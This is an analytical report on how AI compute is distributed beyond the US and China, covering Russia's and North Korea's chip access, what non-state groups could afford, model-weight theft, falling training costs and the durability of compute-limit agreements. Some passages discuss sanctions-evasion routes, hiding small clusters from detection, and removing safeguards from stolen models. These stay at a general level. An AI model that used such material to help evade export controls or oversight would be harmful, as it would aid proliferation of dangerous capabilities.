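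Several richer or larger economies have easier access to American chips than the UAE does. According to the July rule, the United States was then enforcing its licence requirement for the most advanced chips only for certain groups of countries and for companies with Chinese or similar owners. Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, India and most of Europe are outside those groups, and the November rule didn't add them, so their companies can order as many Blackwell chips as they can pay for.

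Some of them also make things that no frontier data centre can do without.

| Place | Essential product | Best-known AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | ASML's lithography machines | Mistral |
| Taiwan | TSMC's chips and advanced packaging | None near the frontier |
| South Korea | High-bandwidth memory from SK Hynix and Samsung | Naver, LG |
| Japan | Chipmaking chemicals and equipment | Sakana AI, Preferred Networks |
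| India | None | Sarvam |

None of these states has both a very large stock of compute and a frontier developer. The French company Mistral comes closest to being a frontier developer, but its open-weight models are weaker than the best Chinese ones. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its owner and most of its computing power are American.

Europe is also trying to get more compute. In February 2025, the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for "AI gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. If the chips were Blackwells, one site would have about as much compute as OpenAI had for GPT-6 Astra. But the leading American projects will be much larger by the time the sites are running.

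India has many engineers and a large market, but its government's AI programme had only about 38,000 GPUs to offer researchers and start-ups in 2025. By the end of that year, SpaceXAI had access to computing power equivalent to about 600,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs.

South Korea arguably has a better claim than the UAE to third place. In October 2025 Nvidia announced that it would supply more than 260,000 GPUs to the Korean government, Samsung, SK, Hyundai and Naver. If they are all Blackwells, they will add about 650,000 H100e, or a third of what China had at the end of 2025. Korean organisations would own these chips, and local engineers could run them. The US government would also hesitate to cut off a country that makes most of the memory in American AI chips. But the five buyers will divide the GPUs, and companies such as Hyundai want them for factories and cars as well as AI models.

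China is still closer to the frontier than any of these states. They have better access to foreign chips but have chosen to buy far fewer, and none of their developers has come as close to the American frontier as China's Moonshot or Z.ai.

### What a coalition could assemble

According to the customs data, about 18% of the world's AI compute is in countries other than the United States and China. That is nearly 4 million H100e out of 22 million, twice China's stock and more than OpenAI and Google DeepMind had between them.

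No coalition could use all of this compute, because American cloud companies own much of it and Chinese companies rent some of it. Some of those rented chips may come up for sale as a result of the November rule.

A coalition could also buy new hardware. A tenth of Nvidia's 2026 production would be 2.3 million H100e, more than China's whole stock at the end of 2025 and over two and a half times what Huawei will make this year. That much capacity would cost about $74 billion at Colossus 2's cost per H100e, and MGX's fund alone could pay for two-thirds of it. The chips would need about 1.9 gigawatts at Abilene's ratio of power to H100e.

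Parts of such a coalition already exist. MGX has invested in a data centre near Paris where Mistral will be the main user, and ASML became Mistral's largest shareholder in 2025. These are commercial deals worth a small fraction of $74 billion, but they link a Gulf investor and a European lithography company to a European AI developer.

Buying Nvidia's chips would leave the coalition dependent on the United States. To avoid that, it would have to design its own chips and have TSMC or Samsung make them. It has the lithography machines, factories and memory that China lacks, and South Korean start-ups such as Rebellions and FuriosaAI already design AI chips. But chip designers everywhere rely on American software, ASML's EUV machines use light sources made in San Diego, and American rules can cover chips that foreign factories make with American technology. Washington could use those rules against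 the coalition, as it has against Huawei.

The coalition would have leverage of its own, since American developers would run short of new chips if TSMC or SK Hynix stopped supplying them. Taiwan and South Korea are unlikely to use it, because they depend on the United States for defence and on American customers for revenue. They would need a strong reason to give up both, such as Washington cutting its allies off from frontier models.

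Even then, the coalition would have to choose where to put the chips, who would run the project and who could use the result. Beijing could settle those questions by order, and China already has developers who know how to train a model only months behind. The coalition would start with Mistral and a few smaller companies, so it could probably match China's compute several years before it matched China's models.

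## Russia, North Korea and non-state groups

Russia, North Korea and non-state groups can't openly buy American AI chips, and none of them makes its own. Russia is the strongest of them, with large technology companies that train their own models, but it probably has less than a hundredth of China's computing power.

### How many chips Russia has

The only published count of Russia's GPUs is an old one, given in March 2025 by a vice-president of Rostelecom, the state-controlled telecoms company. He or she said that Russian data centres held about 10,000 GPUs and would need 70,000 by 2030 (www1.ru, *AI Market in Russia Lacks Video Cards*, 2025). The most popular AI chips were Nvidia's H100 and the older A100, which is about a third as fast. If the 10,000 GPUs were an even mix of the two, they would amount to about 6,600 H100 equivalents (H100e).

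That count may be too low. Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that an Indian drug company had shipped 1,111 advanced Dell servers to Russia between April and August that year. Each server holds eight AI chips, so this route could have supplied almost 8,900. CNews' *Российский бизнес ищет новые каналы поставок GPU-серверов* (2026) reports, citing data from the company Kodik, that thousands of GPU servers reached Russia through unofficial importers in 2024.

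A reasonable central estimate of Russia's stock of AI chips is therefore about 15,000 H100e, though the true figure could be half or twice that. That would be less than 0.1% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, when OpenAI alone had more than 100 times as much. If Russia put every chip into one training run the size of Grok 4's, the run would take almost two years.

Russia's best-known supercomputers are small by current standards. Yandex, the country's leading internet company, built three before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Together they contain 3,776 A100s, with computing power equivalent to about 1,200 H100s, or fewer than seven of Nvidia's current 72-chip racks. One of the three, Chervonenkis, is still the most powerful supercomputer Russia has publicly disclosed, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026).

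In October 2026 Ukrainian drones hit data centres belonging to Yandex and the state-owned bank Sberbank. The sites held about 11% of Russia's data-centre capacity, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026). Specialists quoted by Meduza expected serious damage to all three supercomputers there, because the fans that cool the servers with outside air could have drawn in soot, which conducts electricity. Yandex later said that the machines were undamaged and that it had already moved them (Kommersant, 2026). Nobody outside the company has confirmed this, and Yandex had reason to reassure its customers.

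### Sanctions and import routes

The United States banned sales of advanced chips to Russia in 2022, and Taiwan, South Korea and Japan did the same. To Vima's *Putin Wanted AI Supremacy*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal article, reports that Russia's imports of GPUs and other chips for AI were 84% lower in 2024 than before the war. China and Hong Kong supplied 92% of those imports, up from 22% in 2021.

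The real fall may have been smaller. Russia no longer publishes its customs data, so analysts have to rely on its trading partners' records (Kyiv School of Economics [KSE], 2026). Those records would miss a server that left a third country under a false description.

The unofficial routes seem to have narrowed greatly since then. By Kodik's count, deliveries of GPU servers fell from thousands in 2024 to tens in 2026, and the wait grew from two months to six. Small orders still get through, but a former Russian technology executive told the Journal that the difficulty is "buying them at scale".

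Russia could also rent chips abroad. President Vladimir Putin has signed a decree that lets Russian companies use foreign data centres if the security services agree, according to AsiaOne's *Kazakhstan boosts AI co-operation with Russia* (2026), a Reuters report. Neighbouring Kazakhstan is an obvious candidate. One of its banks, Freedom Holding, is ordering up to 300 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips. At the usual eight chips per server, 300 servers would supply 6,000 H100e, five times as much as Yandex's three supercomputers.

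Russian companies probably couldn't rent much of that. The US rule of November 2026 applies to them as it does to Chinese companies, so a new data centre without a licence could offer them only about 760 H100e. Sberbank is also under full US sanctions.

Russia's remaining option is Chinese chips. Sberbank's chief executive, Herman Gref, wants to run the bank's GigaChat model on them, according to Trivium China's *Russia wants Chinese GPUs* (2026). He went to China in May 2026 to ask for the most advanced chips, but a person familiar with the talks told Reuters that the talks were inconclusive. Huawei already has enormous orders from ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, as Tom's Hardware's *While the U.S. flip-flops on chip sanctions* (2026) reports, so selling to Russia means making a Chinese customer wait.

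Russian companies would also have to adapt their software to Chinese GPUs. The AI director of Reksoft, a Russian software company, says in Vedomosti (2026) that these GPUs are incompatible with some Russian operating systems, lack English documentation and only partly support programs written for Nvidia's CUDA. Reksoft has an interest in stressing these problems because it is setting up a laboratory to help with them, but DeepSeek had similar trouble with Huawei's chips.

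In October 2026, a Russian government working group proposed allowing foreign GPUs in critical infrastructure because there are no Russian ones, according to CNews. Russian chipmakers hope to make chips domestically by 2030 using a 28-nanometre process, which TSMC introduced in 2011.

### Russian models

Sber and Yandex both train large language models. In November 2025 Sber published the weights of GigaChat 3 Ultra, which has 702 billion parameters and uses 36 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3 is almost the same size and took about 2.8 million chip-hours to train. Russia's whole stock of chips could supply that in about eight days. Russia has enough compute to train models like the good Chinese ones of 2024, but a run the size of Grok 4's would need almost 90 times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3's.

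Russian models perform poorly even in Russian, where their developers should have an advantage. In late 2025 the best one ranked 25th on the Russian-language version of LM Arena, a site where users compare models' answers, below older versions of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini.

Russian industry leaders have estimated a much shorter gap of about six months, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russian AI accelerates but sanctions leave it trailing global leaders* (2025). That would put Russia roughly level with China, which is hard to believe given the LM Arena ranking. In September 2026, however, Gref and Yandex's head of AI development acknowledged that Russian AI lagged behind the United States and China, according to BFM.ru (2026).

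Customers' choices also point to a wide gap between Russian and Chinese models. Yandex's models processed only 54% of tokens on the company's own business platform in the first half of 2026, according to Meduza's *Demand for Chinese AI models surged in Russia* (2026). Alibaba's Qwen processed 21.2% and DeepSeek 13.5%. The Chinese models' lower prices are part of the reason.

Some Russian models are built partly on Chinese ones. Yandex began training YandexGPT 5 Pro from the weights of a Qwen model, and T-Bank, another large Russian developer, also builds on Qwen. The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency* argues that Moscow's campaign for technological independence has mostly replaced one foreign supplier with another.

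### Russia's tightest limit

Russia's main constraint is access to chips. Its AI start-ups are short of money, having raised only about $30 million in venture capital in 2024, but Sberbank alone made a profit of about 1.6 trillion roubles that year, or $19 billion at a recent exchange rate. A cluster as large as the one OpenAI used for GPT-6 Astra would cost about $8 billion at Colossus 2's cost per H100e. Sberbank could probably pay for that over a few years if a supplier would sell it the hardware.

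Electricity isn't the main obstacle either. Such a cluster would need only about 200 megawatts, and running it all year would take less than 0.2% of the electricity Russia generates. Putin has named power and grid capacity as bottlenecks, and they may well delay particular sites.

The shortage of researchers is more serious. Russian officials say at least 100,000 IT specialists left in 2022 and haven't returned. Anna Fedosova, an entrepreneur who used to work in the Russian technology industry, estimates that 70% to 80% of the country's best AI workers have left. This is one person's guess, though a Moscow AI executive also said the industry struggles to get funding and grow. Russia's research and development spending has also barely changed as a share of its economy since 2010, according to the Carnegie Endowment.

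For now, the engineers who stayed in Russia don't have enough chips to test all their ideas. If China sold Russia all the chips it wanted, the shortage of researchers would probably become the main limit.

Russia still uses AI in its weapons. A drone needs only one small processor and a modest model to recognise its target, and Ukrainian military intelligence has found Nvidia's Jetson modules, made for robots, in Russian drones. The Jamestown Foundation's *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI* describes Russia's "sovereign" AI as an assembly of imported components.

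### North Korea's research and hardware

North Korea publishes competent but small-scale AI research. Hyuk Kim, who reviewed it for the website 38 North in 2024, found work on nuclear reactor safety, on checking whether people were wearing masks properly, and on war games that used reinforcement learning. He also found that some North Korean researchers had worked with colleagues in China. Such projects can run on a handful of GPUs. The country may be doing more advanced work in secret, but no public evidence suggests that it has its own large language model.

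North Korea's AI hardware seems limited. In 2017 the UN Security Council banned exports of machinery and electrical equipment to the country, including computers and chips. Some still gets in. South Korea's Institute for National Security Strategy reported in 2025 that North Korean researchers had used an Nvidia gaming card for image recognition. But no published trade record or court case shows data-centre chips arriving in the thousands.

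North Korea's strength is hacking. The FBI blamed it for the theft of about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025, the largest such theft on record. North Koreans also take remote jobs at foreign technology companies under false names. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that some of these workers had used its Claude models to pass interviews and do the work, although they apparently couldn't write code or professional English without help. North Korea has therefore already made its operations more effective with American AI, without having to build its own.

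### What stolen cryptocurrency could buy

Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, estimates that North Korean hackers stole $2.02 billion in 2025. At the capital costs per H100e that Epoch AI estimates for Horinger and Colossus 2, the year's theft would have paid for:

- Horinger: $2.02 billion ÷ $79,000 ≈ 26,000 H100e
- Colossus 2: $2.02 billion ÷ $32,000 ≈ 63,000 H100e

A North Korean buyer would have to pay smugglers a premium for Nvidia chips. If the premium added $9,000 to $18,000 to Colossus 2's cost per H100e, the money would buy 40,000 to 50,000 H100e, about three times what Russia has. This shows how little Russia has been able to import.

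North Korea would still be far from the frontier. A cluster with the 250,000 H100e that OpenAI had available for GPT-6 Astra would cost between $8 billion and $20 billion, which North Korea would need four to ten years to steal at its 2025 rate. Stealing enough to pay for the $31.2 billion site at Abilene would take 15 years. The Bank of Korea, South Korea's central bank, values North Korea's economy at about $30 billion a year.

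These figures are generous to North Korea. Three-quarters of its income from theft in 2025 came from one attack, which it may not be able to repeat. Launderers take a share, and American officials believe that much of the rest pays for missiles and nuclear weapons. Electricity would also be a problem. By South Korean estimates, the North generates about 25 billion kilowatt-hours a year. Running 250,000 H100e would use 7% of that with Nvidia's chips, or 18% with chips like those at Horinger, not counting cooling.

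### What non-state groups can afford

Most terrorist and criminal groups have much smaller budgets, though a few have been rich. Researchers at King's College London estimated that Islamic State took in up to $1.9 billion in 2014, when it governed millions of people. Chainalysis counted about $814 million in payments to all ransomware gangs in 2024. By contrast, the September 11 attacks cost al-Qaeda between $400,000 and $500,000, according to the American commission that investigated them.

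| What a group might pay for | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| One training run the size of Grok 4's | $490 million |
| One training run the size of DeepSeek-V3's | $5.6 million |
| One server with eight B300 chips | $360,000–720,000 |
| Renting the same computing power for a month | $29,000 |

The server prices range from about $18,000 per H100e, the manufacturer's cost, to twice that, which a smuggler might charge. The rent is calculated at $2 per H100-hour, the rate implied by the estimate for Grok 4. Such a server has about 2.3 terabytes of fast memory, enough to hold a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, such as Meituan's LongCat 2.0.

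A quarter of Islamic State's 2014 income would have covered a training run the size of Grok 4's, but the group needed that money for fighters and for running cities, and it would also have had to do the experiments that come before such a run. A successful ransomware gang could pay for a training run like DeepSeek-V3's, but it would also have to pay for experiments and find people who knew how to do the work.

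Almost any organised group could run an existing model. The monthly rent shown in the table is less than a tenth of what the September 11 attacks cost to carry out.

### Hiding a large project and a small one

A frontier project is hard to hide because it needs so much power in one place. A cluster of 250,000 H100 equivalents draws about a quarter as much electricity as San Diego, and the site has to get rid of nearly all of that energy as heat. Epoch AI used satellite images to tell when Horinger's buildings started running, including one that used only 42 megawatts. A government could put a data centre underground, but would still need power lines and some way to get the heat out.

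Large purchases leave records too. In trade documents, C4ADS found only $13.4 million worth of diverted Nvidia chips, while a cluster for a frontier training run would cost hundreds of times more. Most chip smuggling into China may go undetected, since Epoch AI assumes that investigators have uncovered only about a quarter of it. But that trade supplies many buyers in a country where reselling the chips is legal. A terrorist group would have to bring a comparable quantity to one site, in a country whose government was probably looking for the group.

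Staffing is the third difficulty. DeepSeek is small for a frontier AI company, yet about 200 researchers wrote its papers. A secret project would need specialists whose absence colleagues would notice, and any of those specialists could reveal it.

These problems mostly disappear at small scale. One eight-chip server uses about 14 kilowatts, roughly as much as two home chargers for electric cars, and fits in a well-ventilated cupboard. Thousands of ordinary businesses own or rent similar machines. A cloud company can check its customers' identities and watch for abuse, but no provider can cut off a group that runs the model offline on its own server.

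DeepSeek trained V3 on a mid-sized cluster of about 2,000 chips. A cluster that size would need a few megawatts and could pass for a normal commercial data centre. North Korea could conceivably hide one, and so could a very rich group with a friendly host government.

### Stealing a finished model

The main objection to ranking these actors so low is that they wouldn't have to train a frontier model if they could steal one. A model's weights are stored as a file, and 1.6 trillion parameters at eight bits each take up 1.6 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

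Russia and North Korea both have the skills to try to steal model weights. Russian intelligence broke into the email accounts of senior Microsoft executives in late 2023, and North Korea already places workers inside foreign companies. In a 2024 report, the research organisation RAND identified 38 ways to attack model weights and judged that no developer could yet be confident of stopping the most capable states. Some companies now limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, so that copying such large files would take long enough for someone to notice.

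Hendrycks and colleagues consider patching known flaws in developers' computers a manageable technical task, but guarding against insiders a much messier one. Companies have to balance security against productivity, because researchers need access to the models they are improving.

Thieves would have the model's full abilities immediately, without paying to train it. They could probably remove the safeguards with some further training, and no company could see how they used the model or close their account. This could be very valuable to North Korea's hackers. A few hundred servers would let them run many copies of the model as assistants around the clock, and $2 billion a year would easily pay for that.

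Anyone who stole a model would still need compute to run it widely. OpenAI has roughly 850,000 H100 equivalents for serving its products, if it still uses half of its capacity for that. Russia has perhaps 15,000 for all uses. Russia could give a stolen model to its intelligence services and weapons designers, but could not use it across its economy or for AI research as the original owner could.

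The thief also couldn't learn how to build the next model from the weights alone, because they don't include the training data, the training software or the results of failed experiments. A spy could steal some of those too. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing secrets about the company's AI chips and the software that runs them. The thief could also use the stolen model to write code and training data for the next one. But testing new ideas takes chips, and the compute behind leading models grows fivefold a year, so the copy would soon be out of date. Since freely downloadable models have recently reached similar levels within months, the thief would mainly gain a head start.

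States would have more reason to steal an AI model if AI could do most AI research by itself. A thief with plenty of chips might then improve its copy almost as fast as the owner improved the original. China has enough compute for this to matter, so theft by China is a greater concern for the race than theft by Russia or North Korea.

### Who could match the frontier

None of these actors could match the best American systems in the next few years. Russia can train respectable models, though they trail well behind the American ones, and it can use better models from China. North Korea might train a modest model, but it would gain far more from using other people's models for hacking and fraud. Terrorist and criminal groups could train small models or further train existing ones, but would otherwise have to use what others have built.

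Russia's position could improve fastest, because it depends on whether one supplier, China, decides to provide chips. China could supply all 70,000 GPUs that Rostelecom says Russia needs by 2030 with less than 5% of the chips Huawei will make in 2026. If those GPUs matched the average speed of Huawei's 2026 chips, they would add about 41,000 H100e. That would nearly quadruple Russia's computing power but leave it with less than a quarter of what OpenAI had for GPT-6 Astra.

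## How falling costs bring more states within reach

Russia would need almost two years to repeat a training run the size of Grok 4's, even if it used every AI chip it has. That estimate is based on 2025 methods, and better methods need less compute. How soon other states can reach the leader's current level depends on how fast costs fall. People often confuse three different costs.

### Chips, training and use

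The price of computing power falls slowest. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* finds that the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023, so the same performance costs about a third less each year. Performance per dollar barely moved until mid-2024, then rose at a rate of about 100% a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

These are purchase prices. Rental prices rose in 2026, and by May an hour on a GPU cost about 30% more, which Epoch AI attributes mainly to OpenAI and Anthropic buying up supply. Countries that can't order the best chips also miss most of the improvement in performance per dollar. In the third quarter of 2025, a dollar bought about seven times as much rated performance on Nvidia's GB300 as on the H20, the slowed-down chip for China.

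The compute needed to train a model to a given level falls faster, but nobody knows how fast. Researchers call this algorithmic progress, although better training data probably accounts for much of it. An older study of 231 language models, cited in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), found that the requirement halved every 8.4 months, which is a 2.7-fold fall each year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold. In February 2026, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* offered a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between two- and 50-fold. The highest serious estimate is about 60-fold, from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, but it depends on subjective weights for different levels of capability. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research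 Institute, in California.)

The range is so wide because an estimate needs the training compute, ability and release date of many models, and companies often keep the compute secret. Some trend lines rest on only a handful of models. The statistical methods also rely on doubtful assumptions, such as all developers having equally good methods at any given time.

The best data on falling costs are for the price of using AI at a given level of performance. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, September 2026) found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. In January 2025, it cost about 30 cents a question to score 75% on GPQA Diamond, an exam in PhD-level science. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did it for 0.04 cents a question. The cost falls fastest when a level of performance is new, at 75-fold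 a year, and slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later.

The 13-fold figure does not directly measure training costs, because a developer can make a model cheaper to run by spending more on training it. One way is to train a small model on far more data than usual, until it matches a larger one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that 10 to 100 times more training compute can cut the compute needed to run a model about tenfold. Cheaper chips and thinner profit margins also lower the price of use. After adjusting for hardware, the same paper credits better algorithms with only a 3.2-fold yearly fall in the price of using open-weight models.

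| Cost | Yearly fall | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Buying a given amount of chip performance | 1.5-fold | Uses rated speeds and typical prices |
| Compute to train to a given level | About tenfold | Could be anywhere from two- to 50-fold |
| Using AI at a given level | 13-fold | Based on benchmarks in maths, science and games |

Cheaper chips and more efficient training help a state that wants to train its own model. Once it has a model, the cost of using it matters.

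### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, set out a simple model of who gains when training becomes cheaper. Money buys a quantity of computing, and computing produces a level of performance:

computing = h(money)

performance = a(computing) = a(h(money))

Better chips and better algorithms each have two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more people can afford it. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance, which helps the biggest spenders too.

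Pilz and his co-authors imagine a large developer, a medium-sized company and an individual, each with a fixed budget. At first none of them can train a model with some new ability. As efficiency improves, the large developer becomes able to do it first, then the company, and finally the individual. By then the large developer has moved on to abilities that the other two cannot afford.

The leader's advantage shrinks only where extra performance stops being useful. Software for reading handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so a richer developer has had little left to gain. The model also makes the generous assumptions that budgets stay constant, everyone has the same methods, and people can use only the AI models they have trained themselves.

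### A worked timeline

Suppose a model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen first appears in December 2026, and that developing it cost $5 billion in compute, including experiments. The figure is hypothetical, but it is about what OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024 and ten times the cost of Grok 4's final training run.

Suppose also that the cost of reaching the same level falls tenfold a year. If chips keep improving at 1.49-fold a year, training has to become 6.7 times as efficient each year. That is a little below Epoch AI's best guess and above most older estimates. The wait until a given budget is enough is:

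years = log(starting cost ÷ budget) ÷ log(yearly fall)

For a budget of $100 million, this is log 50 ÷ log 10, or 1.7 years. The second column of dates assumes that costs fall half as fast, so each tenfold fall takes two years.

| Budget | Costs fall tenfold a year | Costs fall half as fast (3.2-fold a year) |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | August 2027 | April 2028 |
| $100 million | August 2028 | April 2030 |
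| $10 million | August 2029 | April 2032 |

If costs fall at half the rate, every wait doubles. This slower rate requires training to become only 2.1 times as efficient each year, which is close to the bottom of Epoch AI's range. Halving the yearly factor instead, from ten to five, gives dates in between: December 2027, May 2029 and October 2030.

The starting cost matters much less than how fast costs fall. If the first model had cost $10 billion instead of $5 billion, the dates would be less than four months later at the faster rate and about seven months later at the slower one.

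North Korea's hackers stole twice as much as the first of these budgets in 2025, and a successful ransomware gang could afford the last. A country under sanctions is limited more by access to chips than by money, since it may be unable to buy them at any reasonable price. It therefore depends on better methods to get more out of the chips it already has.

Russia has the equivalent of about 15,000 H100 chips. A speculative estimate puts the training compute for a leading 2026 model at 1.3×10^27 FLOP, which would take Russia almost five years with today's methods. If training became 6.7 times as efficient each year, Russia could match that model with a run of about nine months starting in December 2027, or six weeks starting in December 2028. At the slower rate of 2.1 times a year, it would have to wait until December 2029 to start a run that took about six months. These runs would require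 no new chips, but they would leave none for experiments. The estimates also assume that Russian developers learn the new methods as they appear.

### What keeps the frontier concentrated

Leading in AI is getting more expensive, even as the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an estimate that Anthropic paid almost $10 billion for computing power and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. No follower outside the United States is close to matching this spending.

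This growth may not last. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI and Anthropic have been taking a growing share of the world's compute, which they can't do indefinitely. Once their share stops rising, sustaining fourfold annual growth would require the whole industry to more than double its capital spending every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. If the leaders slowed down for this reason, followers could gain on them.

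Demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI, and China's stockpile of foreign high-bandwidth memory is due to run out in 2026. Shortages favor companies that have already placed their orders and delay states that still need to buy chips. A state that already has a few thousand chips can still use better methods during a shortage.

Compute for research is a more lasting advantage, so the $5 billion in the example includes experiments. A follower that copies published methods could skip some of those experiments and catch up sooner, as DeepSeek seems to have done.

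The leaders can also run far more copies of a model. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its rated computing power grew 2.6-fold. Capacity grew faster because the newest chips have better memory and better links to each other, both of which matter a great deal for agents. A state with old chips might therefore train a model as good as the leader's earlier ones but be able to run only a small fraction as many agents as the leader.

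Know-how is harder to measure. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that some developers need up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability. A 61-fold handicap would delay every date in the timeline by 21 months at the faster rate and by about three and a half years at the slower one. Leading developers also publish much less about their methods now, according to Pilz and colleagues. OpenAI described GPT-2's design and training in detail in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing about GPT-4's in 2023. Methods still spread when employees change jobs, information leaks, or another team has the same idea.

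Other evidence suggests that small developers gain less from new algorithms than large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in a run of 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient in a run 30 times larger. Extrapolating to 10^23 operations, the paper put the total gain from this and later changes at more than 20,000-fold. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models the extreme case, in which better algorithms stop helping unless the developer also adds compute.

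If efficiency gains do shrink in smaller training runs, costs would fall more slowly as the required run got smaller, and the $10 million dates would be too early. But the experiments behind this result used at most 10^18 operations, so the figure for 10^23 extends the trend by five orders of magnitude, and they didn't test the effect of better data. By contrast, *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* finds that the compute needed for modest levels of capability fell by up to 8,000-fold over the period it studied, and that technical progress mattered most below the frontier. Small developers therefore seem unlikely to be shut out, although 8,000-fold is the most extreme case.

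All of these forces could delay the dates by years, especially for a state with few experts, but none of them stops the cost of reaching a fixed level of AI capability from falling.

### Reaching a dangerous level without catching up

If training becomes 6.7 times as efficient each year, a state with a fiftieth of the leader's training compute will match the leader's present AI capabilities in about two years without adding a chip. The leader will have the same new methods, and if its training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, it will by then use 25 times as much as it does now. The state's disadvantage in compute will have grown from 50-fold to 1,250-fold, but it will be able to train a model with the same dangerous capabilities as the leader's present one.

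A model that can do harm remains dangerous even when a better one exists elsewhere, though the better model may help with defence. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leading developers could use their stronger models to find and fix software flaws before others can use weaker models to exploit them. They are less hopeful about biology, where even a very capable model might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one.

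Some dangerous tools may never need frontier compute. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth as much compute to train as GPT-3, a language model from the same period. Pilz et al. warn that similar specialised models could help someone develop a biological weapon.

The delay between the leader and the followers still gives governments time to test the new ability, warn others and prepare, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA. In the worked example, the delay would last eight to 17 months for states with $1 billion to spend and access to chips.

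### How long an agreement can last

Falling costs also limit how long an agreement among a few states can keep a dangerous ability out of the world. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes a possible agreement in which states would ban training runs above a certain amount of compute, move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, and let inspectors check that each state complies. The agreement works only while training a dangerous model takes more compute than the limit allows.

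Suppose that training such a model takes 100,000 chips for three months. Better methods would reduce this to 1,000 of the same chips in about four years if efficiency improved threefold a year, two years if tenfold, and less than 14 months if 60-fold. A cluster of 1,000 chips could pass for an ordinary commercial data centre. Inspectors would have to keep lowering the limit and watching smaller sites, or start with a very low limit. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) reaches the same conclusion.

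More countries would also have to join an agreement. In 2026 an agreement between the United States and China would cover nearly every developer close to the frontier. By August 2027, at the faster rate in the worked example, it would also need to cover any state that could spend $1 billion and buy the chips, including the UAE, Saudi Arabia, South Korea and much of Europe. Pilz and colleagues expect a pause among leading developers to work only while few others have the same capabilities, and think a long pause might require worldwide coordination and strict control of compute.

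Even an agreement between two countries can weaken with time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leader and a follower that both stop improving their AI but keep installing chips. The follower starts six months behind, but it would need 12 months to catch up if it cheated at the start of the pause, because it relies heavily on copying the leader and copying becomes less useful as the gap closes. Two years later, its larger stock of chips would let it catch up in under six months.

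The leader then has less time to notice and respond, so it has to pay for closer monitoring. In Gan's example, after about 19 months the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 32 months, which is still shorter than the five-year pause the AI Futures Project has proposed. Doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start. Gan's numbers are illustrative and depend on assumptions about what each government values and how fast AI would improve. The model also has only two countries, so it leaves out others catching up.

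An agreement could last longer if it also slowed the search for better methods. Barnett thinks governments would need to restrict some AI research to hold back progress for more than a few months. He sees some reason for hope because few people can advance the frontier, and others might notice if a government recruited many of them for a secret project. That advantage would disappear if AI systems could do the research.

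It isn't clear whether limiting compute would slow research enough on its own. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) finds that only very tight limits would slow algorithmic progress dramatically, whereas *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests that much of this progress depends on ever larger training runs and could slow substantially without them. If the second finding holds, a cap on training runs would also delay smaller states in getting round it. Negotiators couldn't safely rely on that delay, because a method is almost impossible to take back once someone has discovered it.

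## What openly released models give to other states and groups

The dates in the worked timeline are based on the assumption that every state or group has to train its own model. Those that use an openly released model don't have to wait until they can train one. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026, anyone with a fast internet connection and enough disk space could download a model about three months behind the best American ones.

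### What a download contains

Anyone who downloads an openly released model gets the weights and usually the code to run them. They can keep the model on their own servers, train it further and combine it with other software. UK AISI adds that no data returns to the developer, and that the developer can't change or withdraw the copy. The last point matters to any government that worries the United States or China might cut off its access.

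Openly released models almost always come without their training data. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* reports that Moonshot published some of its training software and described how it collected its data, but did not release the data, so nobody else could reproduce the model from scratch. Nvidia's page for K3 lists even the amount of training text as undisclosed.

This is why "open-weight" and "open-source" mean different things. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open-source software, also expects an AI developer to describe the training data well enough for a skilled person to build a similar system. Tom's Hardware reports that none of the 16 notable open releases Mozilla examined met this requirement. Some less capable models come much closer. For example, the American institute Ai2 publishes the training data for its OLMo models.

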